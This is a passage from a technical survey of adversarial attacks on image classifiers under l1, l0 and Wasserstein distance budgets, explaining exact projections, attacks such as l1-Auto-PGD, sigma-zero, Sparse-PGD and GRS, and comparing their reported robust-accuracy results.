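Σ max(0, min(|u_i| − λ, r_i)) = ε.

In the example, the room is 0.1 upwards for the first coordinate, 0.5 downwards for the second and 0.8 upwards for the third. At λ = 0 the sum on the left is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25, which exceeds the budget of 0.2 by 0.05. The first coordinate stays at the edge of the box until λ reaches 0.2, so at first only the other two shrink as λ rises, and the sum falls twice as fast as λ grows. The sum reaches 0.2 at λ = 0.025, which gives δ = (0.1, −0.075, 0.025).

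Clipping to the box first and then projecting onto the ℓ1 ball also uses the whole budget, but it does not give the nearest point, because the projection shrinks the first coordinate after clipping has already reduced it.

| Method | Final δ | ℓ1 norm | Euclidean distance from u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto the ball, then clip | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.229 |
| Clip, then project onto the ball | (0.083, −0.083, 0.033) | 0.2 | 0.218 |
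| Exact projection | (0.1, −0.075, 0.025) | 0.2 | 0.203 |

The threshold equation is easy to solve because its left side is piecewise linear and decreasing in λ. The slope changes only where a coordinate leaves the edge of the box, at λ = |u_i| − r_i, or reaches zero, at λ = |u_i|. Croce and Hein sort these 2d values and go through them in order until the left side drops below ε, then solve a linear equation for λ within that segment. Sorting takes most of the time, so the method runs in O(d log d), the same as the usual projection onto the ball alone.

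Das Gupta, Kumar and Xiao (2010) had already solved the exact projection for sparse signals in *L1 Projections with Box Constraints*, with an algorithm whose worst-case running time is linear in d. Croce and Hein also mention a 2019 derivation of the formula, which they learned of after their paper was accepted. Their contribution was to use the exact projection in ℓ1 attacks and to work out how much its absence had weakened earlier ones.

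### How much budget clipping loses

The example is an instance of a general result, which Croce and Hein state as a lemma. Write P(u) for the exact projection of a proposed perturbation u, and A(u) for the approximate one, which projects onto the ball and then clips. Then for every u,

‖P(u)‖1 ≥ ‖A(u)‖1.

The inequality is strict whenever the ball projection falls outside the box and the exact projection uses the whole budget. Both projections follow the same formula with different values of λ, but the approximate method ignores the box when it chooses λ. It therefore overestimates how much of the budget the coordinates can use, and subtracts too much from all of them. In the example, it used a λ of 0.1 when 0.025 was enough.

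Croce and Hein describe the approximate projection as hiding part of the feasible set. It leaves feasible points unchanged, so none is strictly out of reach, but an attack usually makes progress by overshooting both limits and being projected back, and the approximate projection keeps returning it to the interior. They simulated this with random images and steps of ℓ1 length 12, the whole budget. When a step changed fewer than about 50 coordinates, the exact projection returned a point on the surface of the ℓ1 ball, while the approximate one returned a point far inside it.

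The box matters more under the ℓ1 norm than under the other norms. An ℓ1 budget of 12 would allow a single coordinate to change by 12, but the box never allows a change of more than 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 restricts each coordinate far more tightly than the box does, except for pixels that are nearly black or at full brightness.

### How many coordinates to change at once

Under ℓ1, the steepest step, like the Frank-Wolfe target, changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient, because each unit of ℓ1 length raises the loss most there. On a CIFAR-10 image, a hundred such steps can change at most 100 of the 3,072 values, and may change far fewer. Maini and colleagues point out that the attack can also get stuck if the chosen value is already at 0 or 1, because every step then pushes that same value out of range.

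*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) avoids this problem with an attack called SLIDE (sparse ℓ1 descent). SLIDE ranks the coordinates by the size of their gradients and moves all those above a chosen percentile by the same amount. The usual setting on CIFAR-10 is the top 1%, so each step changes about 31 values. SLIDE skips coordinates that are already at the edge of the box and cannot move further. On undefended networks, it raised the loss much more than either single-coordinate PGD or a Frank-Wolfe attack. Korotkova and Katrutsa's comparison did not include a PGD attack of this kind. Maini and colleagues use a similar step but change a random number of coordinates, between 5 and 20, each time.

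The steepest step changes one coordinate, but both attacks change several for practical reasons. Croce and Hein found that the box partly justifies this. Suppose an attack may use the whole budget in one step from x, staying within both the ball and the box. The best step moves the coordinate with the largest absolute gradient to the edge of the box, then does the same with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. With x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), ε = 0.2 and a gradient of (3, −1, 0.5), it moves the first coordinate up by 0.1 and the second down by 0.1, so δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0). The predicted gain in loss is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the single-coordinate step after clipping.

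If pixel values were uniformly random, each coordinate would have room to change by 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 should fill about 24 coordinates. The exact expected number is 24.7. Real pixel values are not uniform, and the right number depends on the image and the gradient. The estimate also assumes a single step that uses the whole budget. A step of length 0.1 would usually fit into one coordinate, so the estimate is a better guide to how many coordinates a finished perturbation should change than to how many each step should change.

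### ℓ1-Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein therefore let the number of coordinates, k, vary during the attack. As in SLIDE, an update moves each of the k coordinates with the largest gradients by η/k, where η is the step size. The attack sets k and η automatically.

The attack starts with k at 20% of all coordinates and η equal to ε. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 12, the first step moves about 614 values by 0.02 each. After every 4% of the run, the attack takes the perturbation with the highest loss so far, counts the coordinates it changes, and sets k to that number divided by 1.5. If the best perturbation changes 450 values, the next steps change 300. The attack therefore explores widely at first and later concentrates on a few coordinates. By the end of a run, k was typically around 2ε, close to the theoretical figure, although the rule does not guarantee this.

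The step size depends on how k changes. If the new k is less than 95% of the old one, the perturbation is still becoming sparser, so η goes back to ε and the attack continues from the best point found. Otherwise η shrinks by a factor of 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. (The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 versions of Auto-PGD use the progress of the loss instead.)

The full attack also deliberately begins outside the budget. It spends the first 30% of its steps with a budget of 3ε, the next 30% with 2ε and the last 40% with ε, always within the box. At each change it projects its current point onto the smaller set and continues. Croce and Hein reason that the worst perturbations probably lie on low-dimensional faces of the feasible set, which an attack moving within that set may take many steps to find. The same points are in the interior of a larger ball, where they are easier to approach. After the final projection,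 the attack still has 40% of its steps left to correct the result, unlike one that shrinks its perturbation only once, at the end.

### The CIFAR-10 tests

Croce and Hein tested the attack against twelve models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 12. The table gives robust accuracy for four of the models. Croce and Hein trained the first with ℓ1-Auto-PGD. Maini and colleagues trained the second, AVG, on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations together. Rice and colleagues trained the third against ℓ2 attacks, and Xu and Yang designed the fourth for ℓ∞ robustness.

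EAD, ALMA, B&B and FAB are minimum-norm attacks, so they succeed on an image if they find an adversarial perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of at most 12. The first number in each cell comes from a low computational budget of 100 steps per attack, or 900 for EAD. The second comes from a high budget, which was ten restarts of 100 steps for SLIDE and B&B, nine restarts for FAB, 1,000 steps for ALMA and 9,000 steps for EAD. ℓ1-Auto-PGD had five runs of 100 steps with the cross-entropy loss and five with a second loss.

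| Attack | Trained with ℓ1-Auto-PGD | AVG (three norms) | Rice and colleagues (ℓ2) | Xu and Yang (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 84.6% | 89.1% | 83.8% |
| EAD | 64.6 / 63.3 | 51.8 / 50.0 | 37.7 / 33.9 | 20.1 / 18.1 |
| ALMA | 65.0 / 61.4 | 54.2 / 49.7 | 45.2 / 32.4 | 24.0 / 14.5 |
| FAB | 67.5 / 65.9 | 61.8 / 59.5 | 37.0 / 30.3 | 27.8 / 17.7 |
| B&B | 62.4 / 59.9 | 52.1 / 49.0 | 35.2 / 24.2 | 14.7 / 7.8 |
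| SLIDE | 66.6 / 65.9 | 53.8 / 52.3 | 32.3 / 28.1 | 18.2 / 13.9 |
| ℓ1-Auto-PGD | 61.3 / 60.3 | 50.4 / 46.8 | 27.1 / 24.2 | 10.9 / 7.7 |

With the low budget, ℓ1-Auto-PGD gave the lowest robust accuracy on every model except one with masked gradients. Its lead over the next best white-box attack was 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points on the four models whose training included ℓ1 perturbations, and 3.8 to 5.3 points on the other seven.

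With more computation, most of that lead over B&B disappeared, though not the lead over the other attacks. On the model from Rice and colleagues, an 8.1-point gap with B&B closed completely. However, the attacks differ in how long each step takes. For 100 steps on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, SLIDE took about 25 seconds, ℓ1-Auto-PGD 27 and B&B 149. On ImageNet, B&B took 3,612 seconds and ℓ1-Auto-PGD 254. The similar times for SLIDE and ℓ1-Auto-PGD suggest that exact projection adds very little to an attack's running time.

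Croce and Hein seem to have treated the rival attacks fairly. B&B's own method for choosing a starting point crashed, so they started it from random CIFAR-100 images. They also replaced its default single run of 1,000 steps with ten shorter runs because these worked much better. They gave SLIDE its usual 1% setting, which was not the best for every model.

### Reported and re-measured robustness

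Maini and colleagues reported that AVG was 54.0% robust to ℓ1 perturbations of norm 12. Croce and Hein measured 46.8% using ℓ1-AutoAttack, which combines ℓ1-Auto-PGD with two other attacks. For Xu and Yang's model, the reported figure was 59.63%, and Croce and Hein measured 7.6%.

The 54.0% robust accuracy came entirely from Maini and colleagues' version of PGD. Their other two ℓ1 attacks, which used no gradients, left robust accuracy at 77.0% and 80.7%. One run of ℓ1-Auto-PGD lowered it from 54.0% to 50.4%, five runs lowered it to 48.9%, and adding the runs with the second loss lowered it to 46.8%. Restarts and the second loss account for about half of this 7.2-point correction. Exact projection can explain at most part of the rest.

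It explains even less of the correction to Xu and Yang's figure, which came from an evaluation that was much too weak. A single run of SLIDE, a 2019 attack that uses the approximate projection, reduces their model's robust accuracy to 18.2%, so an existing attack would have accounted for about 41 of the correction's 52 percentage points.

### What exact projection contributed

The most direct evidence comes from Croce and Hein's experiment on two models, the one trained with ℓ1-Auto-PGD and the one from Rice and colleagues. They ran two older attacks (SLIDE and the one from Maini and colleagues) and two versions of ℓ1-Auto-PGD for 100 steps, each once with the exact projection and once with the approximate one. The exact projection did better in almost every case. It improved the older attacks slightly and ℓ1-Auto-PGD more, especially on the model from Rice and colleagues. The older attacks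 tended to level off early, and ℓ1-Auto-PGD did better with 25 steps than they did with 100. Starting with the larger budgets improved the results further.

A better choice of k accounts for some of the difference. Croce and Hein tried SLIDE with five values of k, from 0.1% to 10% of the coordinates. On the model trained with ℓ1-Auto-PGD, moving from 1% to 3% lowered SLIDE's result from 66.6% to 64.4%, closing about two-fifths of the gap to ℓ1-Auto-PGD's 61.3%. On the model from Rice and colleagues, 1% was already the best value, and the gap remained at 5.2 points. These tests don't fully separate the effect of the exact projection from those of the changing k, the changing step size and the larger starting budgets, but they suggest that the exact projection is most useful to an attack that takes long, sparse steps, as ℓ1-Auto-PGD does. SLIDE's steps had an ℓ1 length of about 3, a quarter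 of the length in the simulation, so clipping probably weakened it less than the simulation suggests.

Clipping weakens an attack far more when it removes more of the perturbation and happens only at the end. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added a cap on the change to any single coordinate. The same threshold formula covers this case, with r_i the smaller of the cap and the room in the box. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with an ℓ1 budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, ℓ1-Auto-PGD succeeded on 92.2% of correctly classified images when it projected exactly after every step, but on 46.7% when it ran without the cap and clipped its finished perturbations. For FMN, a minimum-norm attack, the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%. Clipping probably weakens FMN more because FMN looks for perturbations that barely cause an error, so removing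 even a little of one undoes the error. These gaps greatly overstate the problem with SLIDE, which clips after every step and can use later steps to recover some of the loss.

### Where ℓ1-Auto-PGD misses perturbations

Shirian and colleagues also ran the attacks without the extra cap, on undefended networks, with 100 steps and no restarts. ℓ1-Auto-PGD did best on the CIFAR-10 networks, but not on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. With a budget of 20, it fooled the transformer on 63.5% of correctly classified images, compared with 71.1% for SLIDE and 76.0% for FMN.

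When Shirian and colleagues then capped every coordinate's change at 32/255, ℓ1-Auto-PGD's success rate on the transformer rose to 78.75%. Every perturbation that satisfies the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack had missed many successful perturbations inside its own feasible set. They attribute this to limited computation. In a separate test on another ImageNet network, raising the number of runs from one to five increased the uncapped success rate from 88.7% to 92.4% and the capped rate from 92.7% to 94.4%, which halved the gap. Exact projection lets an attack use its whole budget, but it doesn't ensure that the attack finds the right coordinates to change.

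### Training against ℓ1 attacks

Adversarial training needs an attack that stays effective as the model adapts to it, and the older ℓ1 attacks often did not. When Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network only on their ℓ1 version of PGD, it kept 69.1% accuracy against that attack but 7.9% against all their ℓ1 attacks together. Croce and Hein saw the same failure when training with ten-step SLIDE. The network was at first robust to both SLIDE and ℓ1-Auto-PGD, but after about 4,000 training steps its accuracy under ℓ1-Auto-PGD fell almost to zero, while it still appeared robust under SLIDE.

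Croce and Hein suspect that an attack with a fixed k produces perturbations that are all about equally sparse, so the network learns to resist only those. Tramèr and Boneh had dealt with a similar problem by choosing SLIDE's percentile at random for each attack and taking 20 steps instead of 10. Raising k from 1% to 5% of the coordinates also prevented the collapse in Croce and Hein's experiments, but the resulting model was only about 50% robust.

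Training with ten steps of ℓ1-Auto-PGD did not collapse. The resulting network kept 59.7% accuracy against EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, B&B and a black-box attack combined, 7.9 points more than the next best model. It is also the only one of the twelve models on which B&B reduced accuracy further than ℓ1-AutoAttack did, to 59.9% compared with 60.3%. Croce and Hein think the network had slightly overfitted to the attack used in its training. The difference is four images out of 1,000, so the evidence for overfitting is weak, but it is a good reason to test such a model with attacks not used in its training.

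## The ℓ0 norm: changing only a few pixels

An ℓ1 budget favours perturbations with few changed coordinates but does not require them. An ℓ0 budget of k allows at most k coordinates to change, and only the box limits how far each one moves. The changes are usually visible, since a pixel can go from black to white. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) compares them to failed pixels or dirt on a windshield. Projection onto an ℓ0 budget is exact and fast, but projected gradient descent still works poorly because choosing which coordinates to change is hard.

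### Why the set is not convex

The set of permitted perturbations isn't convex. With k = 1, for example, (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) are both permitted, but their midpoint, (0.25, 0.25), is not, because it changes two coordinates. The set consists of many flat pieces, one for each choice of k coordinates. There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Within one piece the only constraint is the box, so an attack can follow the gradient as it would under ℓ∞. Moving between pieces is harder. A Frank-Wolfe step, for example, mixes two permitted perturbations and may produce one that changes more than k coordinates.

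### Which coordinates the projection keeps

Let u be a proposed perturbation, and let c_i be the change to coordinate i after clipping to the box. If coordinate i stays unchanged, it adds u_i² to the squared distance from u. If it changes, the best it can do is c_i, which adds (u_i − c_i)². Allowing it to change therefore reduces the squared distance by

φ_i = u_i² − (u_i − c_i)².

These gains don't depend on each other, so the projection sets the k coordinates with the largest φ_i to c_i and leaves the rest at their original values. If the change to each coordinate is also capped, only the clipping changes.

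Colour images raise the question of what to count. Each pixel has three colour values, which papers on sparse attacks call features. Croce and Hein count a pixel as changed if any of its three features changes, so they add up φ over the three and keep the k pixels with the largest totals. Other attacks count features separately. The choice can change the result, as in this image of two pixels:

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
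|---|---|---|
| Original colour | (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Proposed change | (0.5, 0.1, 0) | (0.25, −0.2, 0.2) |
| Change after clipping | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | (0.25, −0.2, 0.2) |
| Gain φ of each feature | 0.09, 0.01, 0 | 0.0625, 0.04, 0.04 |
| Gain φ of the pixel | 0.10 | 0.1425 |

With a budget of one pixel, the projection keeps all three changes to B. With a budget of one feature, it keeps only the change to A's red value. Before clipping to the box, A's proposed change is larger than B's, with a squared length of 0.26, so a rule that ignored the box would wrongly choose pixel A in the one-pixel case.

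### How PGD-ℓ0 gets stuck

PGD-ℓ0, which Croce and Hein built on this projection, repeats

δ ← P_k(δ + η·∇L/‖∇L‖1),

where P_k is the projection and η the step size. Suppose it may change one of two grey pixels, both at 0.5, and the first step proposes (0.3, 0.29). The projection keeps 0.3 and resets the other pixel to zero. If the next step adds (0.1, 0.35), the proposal is (0.4, 0.35), and the projection keeps the first pixel again, although the gradient now favours the second by more than three to one. A new pixel has to overtake in one step what a chosen pixel has accumulated over many.

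Longer steps make it easier to switch pixels. On CIFAR-10, *Sparse-RS* (2020) used a step size that moves each feature by 0.5 on average, half the full range. But with such long steps, the choice of pixels depends almost entirely on the latest gradient. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) describes PGD-ℓ0 as very likely to get trapped in local maxima, and *SegPAR* (2026) also attributes this to the non-convex constraint.

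In 2019, PGD-ℓ0 was still a useful attack that took little compute. On MNIST, when allowed to change four or more pixels, it did better than every other attack Croce and Hein tried. It did worse on larger images. When allowed to change 100 pixels on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it succeeded on 39.3% of images, compared with 64.0% for their black-box attack, CornerSearch. CornerSearch tries eight extreme colours at every pixel, then combines the changes that worked best individually. The first stage alone takes 401,408 queries at that image size.

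### How well the gradient predicts a pixel's effect

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas an ℓ0 attack may change a pixel by its full range. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a bound on the resulting error. Let the margin be the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so that the attack succeeds when the margin is negative. If g is the margin's gradient at a pixel with C colour channels, then changing that pixel by v changes the margin by Δm, where

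|Δm − g·v| ≤ λC/2.

Here λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the pixel's colour changes. If each channel could move by only 8/255, the bound would be about a thousand times smaller.

The paper also measured the error directly. It stopped a search shortly before step 1,000, tried adding each unused pixel in turn, and compared the actual change in margin with the predicted one. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet models. On one ImageNet model, the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted decreases should have lowered the margin by 0.074 on average, but they raised it by 0.020.

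The gradient is a better guide to which pixels an attack should stop changing than to which it should start changing. On the four robust ImageNet models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removing a pixel and 0.06 to 0.12 for adding one.

### σ-zero

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, present a minimum-norm attack that never fixes the number of changes. It counts features, and replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

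ℓ̂0(δ) = Σ δ_i²/(δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

Each term is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for a large change. For δ = (0.3, −0.1, 0.05), the terms are 0.99, 0.91 and 0.71, which add up to 2.61 instead of the true count of 3. The formula is useful because its slope is more than 200 times steeper at a change of 0.01 than at 0.3, so minimising the sum shrinks small changes and barely affects large ones.

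The attack minimises

M(x + δ) + ℓ̂0(δ)/d,

where d is the number of features. M is the margin plus 1 while the model is right, and zero once it is wrong. The penalty can never exceed 1, so causing an error takes priority over sparsity without any weight to tune. Starting from δ = 0, each step does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to δ.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute component, which becomes 1 or −1.
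3. Subtract η times this gradient from δ, then clip x + δ to the box. The step size η starts at 1 and falls along a cosine curve.
4. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
5. If the model is now wrong, raise τ by 0.01η, and save δ if it has the fewest changed features so far. If the model is still right, lower τ by 0.01η.

The normalisation in step 2 matters most once the model misclassifies the input. M's gradient is then zero, and dividing by d makes the penalty's gradient tiny. Normalising the gradient makes the largest change as big as in any other step. The threshold is necessary because the smooth penalty shrinks changes without making them exactly zero. A new feature has to exceed τ in a single step, but it doesn't have to displace another as it would in PGD-ℓ0, which allows only a fixed number of changed features.

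Cinà and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, the full attack changed a median of 32 features out of 3,072. Without any threshold, the median was 3,070. With the threshold fixed at 0.3, it was still 32, so adapting the threshold added little there. Adapting it helped much more without the normalisation, when the median was 65 with an adaptive threshold and 505 with a fixed one.

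### σ-zero against earlier minimum-norm attacks

Cinà and colleagues tested 18 models on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and 1,000 ImageNet images. They ran σ-zero for 1,000 steps, or 2,000 queries, with the same settings throughout. The table gives the median number of changed features for some of the models. VFGA adds random noise to selected features. Cinà and colleagues started B&B in two ways, and the table shows the better result.

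| Dataset and model | VFGA | FMN | B&B | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-DDN | 27 | 29 | 18 | 16 |
| MNIST, CNN-Trades | 57 | 24 | 18 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 11 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 24 | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with ℓ1-Auto-PGD | 51 | 52 | 34 | 32 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 14 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| ImageNet, robust transformer | 66 | 58 | 31 | 23 |

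FMN also made 2,000 queries per image, B&B made between 2,000 and 3,700, and VFGA usually made fewer. Images that the model already gets wrong count as zero changes in the median perturbation sizes. This rule applies to every attack, but it makes inaccurate models look easier to fool. On two robust ImageNet models, the median was zero for every attack.

B&B came closest to σ-zero but was far slower, taking 232 seconds per image on the undefended ImageNet model compared with σ-zero's 1.2. With about 200 queries instead of 2,000, σ-zero was still much faster but lost most of its lead in perturbation size. It changed a median of 43 features on the model trained with ℓ1-Auto-PGD, where B&B changed 37, and the two tied on both ImageNet models in the table.

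### Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu keep the fixed budget but separate where to change an image from how much. They write the perturbation as

δ = p ⊙ m,

where p holds a possible change for every pixel, m is a mask with a 1 for each of the k chosen pixels and a 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Sign steps update p within the box. The mask comes from a continuous score for each pixel, which the attack updates by gradient ascent, and the k highest scores determine the chosen pixels. An unchosen pixel keeps its score, so it can catch up over several steps instead of starting again from zero. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the attack still hasn't succeeded, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores.

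One version of the attack updates p only at the chosen pixels, another updates it everywhere, and neither is always stronger. Zhong and Liu ran both for 10,000 steps with a budget of 20 pixels. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the stronger version reduced accuracy to 9.0%, compared with 25.2% for PGD-ℓ0.

It left accuracy at 75.3% on a model that they had trained with Sparse-PGD itself, whereas Sparse-RS reduced accuracy to 36.2% without using gradients. Sparse-RS starts with random pixels in random extreme colours, swaps a few at a time, and keeps a swap only if it improves the attack's objective. Zhong and Liu attribute this failure to gradient masking, which they find in many sparse attacks. They therefore evaluate models with sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of both versions of Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS.

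Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with these attacks at fixed budgets of features, stopping it as soon as it met the budget. They gave the gradient attacks 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS 2,000. With 100 features on ImageNet, σ-zero had the highest success rate on all six models, by 4 to 13 percentage points. Cinà and colleagues count 17 wins in 18 configurations, which is somewhat generous because another attack did better at 24 features on five of the twelve MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, though never by more than a percentage point. They also report that σ-zero beat the competing ℓ0 attacks in AttackBench, a benchmark that gives every attack the same query budget.

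### Testing each swap before accepting it

Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, combines the gradient with the swaps of Sparse-RS. It chooses pixels at random, with higher probability for those the gradient ranks higher, following this ranking loosely for additions and closely for removals. It sets each colour channel of a new pixel to an extreme value, in the direction of the gradient's sign. GRS then runs the model and keeps the swap only if the margin falls. It avoids proposing the same pixels again until it accepts a swap.

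A simplified calculation in the paper shows how much this test can matter. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and an attack may change 20 pixels, of which ten must be helpful for it to succeed. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most once in about 70 million steps. An attack that makes random swaps and keeps only those that help needs about 300 steps. In the experiments, making GRS accept every swap raised the models' robust accuracy by 9 to 29 points.

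The table gives robust accuracy with budgets of 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. Each attack had 10,000 steps, which is 20,000 queries for the gradient attacks and 10,000 for Sparse-RS. The Sparse-PGD column shows the better of that attack's two versions.

| Model | PGD-ℓ0 | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 23.7% | 23.3% | 9.4% | 7.2% | 4.6% |
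| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 15.1% | 26.9% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with Sparse-PGD | 75.7% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 29.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet, robust transformer | 55.1% | 37.2% | 30.5% | 40.3% | 26.4% |

Across 18 settings, GRS was within one point of sparse-AutoAttack or stronger on 17, with 20,000 queries per image instead of up to 50,000.

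σ-zero does poorly on CIFAR-10 here, but it was minimising features while the budget was in pixels. Twenty pixels contain 60 features. If σ-zero finds an adversarial example with 24 changed features in 24 different pixels, the comparison counts it as a failure, even though an attack that concentrated its changes could have used more than twice as many features. The comparison by Cinà and colleagues had the opposite bias, because Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS were designed for pixels and had to work with a budget of features.

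The mismatch mattered less on ImageNet, where σ-zero was statistically tied with GRS on two robust ResNet-50 models and ahead of both Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS. One version of the attack in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a smooth penalty that counts whole pixels. Giving σ-zero such a penalty would make the comparison with GRS fairer. On the existing evidence, σ-zero is the better choice when the budget counts features, and GRS is better when it counts pixels.

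## Distances whose projection has no simple formula

The norms so far do not depend on where a change happens. Shuffling the entries of δ leaves each norm the same, although moving a bright spot by one pixel looks quite different from moving it across the picture. Some distances take position or appearance into account, but projecting onto the set of perturbations within their budget takes more than clipping or sorting. An attack has to solve an optimisation problem after every gradient step, or approximate the solution, and a poor approximation can make a fragile model look robust.

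### Moving pixel mass

The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as mass. Moving an amount m over D pixels contributes m·D, and the distance between two images with the same total mass is the smallest sum of these contributions that turns one image into the other. In a row of four pixels, x = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), moving 0.1 from the second pixel to the third gives a distance of 0.1, and moving 0.1 from the first to the fourth gives 0.3. The two changes are the same size in every ℓp norm.

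Formally, a transport plan Π lists the mass Π_ij that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij is the distance between them. The Wasserstein distance between images x and z is

W(x, z) = the minimum of Σ Π_ij·C_ij over all Π ≥ 0 whose rows sum to x and whose columns sum to z.

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter proposed using this distance to limit attacks in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019). They scale each image to a total mass of 1, so a radius of 0.1 lets an attacker move 10% of the mass by one pixel, or 5% by two.

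Their definition had a loophole, which Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*. Scaling both images to the same mass removes any difference in brightness, so a dimmed picture is at distance zero from the original. Dividing pixel values by 30 made 86% of MNIST test images fool a model that Wong and colleagues had trained against Wasserstein attacks. Hu and colleagues therefore require the perturbed image to keep its original total mass.

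The four-pixel row also shows why projection is hard. Suppose the radius is 0.3 and a gradient step gives δ = (−0.2, 0, 0, 0.2), which has a transport distance of 0.6. Halving δ would bring it within the radius, but the nearest permitted perturbation is (−0.11, 0.03, −0.03, 0.11). It moves 0.11 from the first pixel to the second, 0.08 from the second to the third and 0.11 from the third to the fourth, for a total transport distance of 0.3. Its Euclidean distance from δ is 0.134, compared with 0.141 for the halved version. The projection changes two pixels that the gradient step left unchanged, which neither clipping nor rescaling could do.

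### Projected Sinkhorn iterations

Exact projection is a quadratic programme with one variable for every pair of pixels, or about a million for each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image. A general-purpose solver is too slow to run after every gradient step. Wong and colleagues made the problem easier by adding an entropy term. If w is the image after the gradient step, they minimise

½‖w − z‖2² + γ·Σ Π_ij log Π_ij

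over z and Π, subject to the transport constraints and the budget. The best plan then has the form Π_ij = a_i·b_j·exp(−ψC_ij), where ψ acts as a price on distance. Their algorithm repeats three cheap updates:

1. Choose the numbers a_i so that the rows of Π sum to x.
2. Choose the numbers b_j so that the columns match the current estimate of z.
3. Adjust ψ to bring the transport cost towards the budget.

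The name comes from Sinkhorn's method of rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix in turn. Wong and colleagues also let mass move only within a 5×5 window around its starting pixel. With this restriction, projecting a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images took 30 to 40 iterations of about 0.02 seconds each.

The entropy term favours plans that spread mass over many pixels. Wong and colleagues note that the result still satisfies the Wasserstein budget, so the approximation doesn't create invalid adversarial examples. But it can return a point far inside the budget.

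Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) measured this error in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*. They took two random 400-pixel images 0.797 apart and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. The result should have been at a distance of 0.5, but projected Sinkhorn returned points at 0.267 to 0.437, depending on γ. With a radius of 1, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but projected Sinkhorn moved it to a distance of 0.356 to 0.555.

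This projection moves even feasible points towards the original image, which the approximate ℓ1 projection does not, and with small step sizes PGD barely lowered a model's accuracy. Reducing γ makes the projection more accurate, but requires more iterations and eventually causes numerical overflow.

### Exact projection by bisection

Wu and colleagues run the attack on the transport plan Π instead of the image. The perturbed image is the column sums of Π, so ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient. After a gradient step produces a proposed plan G, they penalize transport with weight λ and find the plan nearest to G − λC whose rows have the right sums. Each row is a separate problem, which the sorting method for the ℓ1 ball solves. A higher λ lowers the plan's transport cost, so bisection, which halves an interval repeatedly, finds the λ that just meets the budget.

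For example, suppose the first pixel in the row of four holds 0.4 and the gradient step distributes it as (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.2), which sums to 0.6. With λ = 0, subtracting 0.067 from each positive entry brings the sum back to 0.4, and this row of the plan has a transport cost of 0.43. With λ = 0.05, the penalties for the four destinations are 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. Subtracting them gives (0.3, 0.05, −0.1, 0.05), and setting the negative entry to zero makes the sum exactly 0.4. The transport cost falls to 0.20.

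This projection finds the exact nearest plan, which is slightly different from finding the nearest image. Both versions allow the same perturbed images, though, and in the 400-pixel test PGD on plans found the nearest image to three decimal places.

Wu and colleagues also built a Frank-Wolfe attack, which solves a linear subproblem over the same plans. Rounding errors can push its solution outside the budget, so they again add a small entropy term. The table gives the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network, which is 94.8% without an attack. "Iterations" are those needed for each projection or linear subproblem.

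| Attack | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.003 | Radius 0.005 | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, projected Sinkhorn, original γ | 93.0% | 89.5% | 85.7% | 33 |
| PGD, projected Sinkhorn, smaller γ | 89.9% | 78.3% | 65.6% | 79 |
| PGD, exact projection | 30.3% | 5.6% | 3.4% | 15 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 33.5% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 15 |

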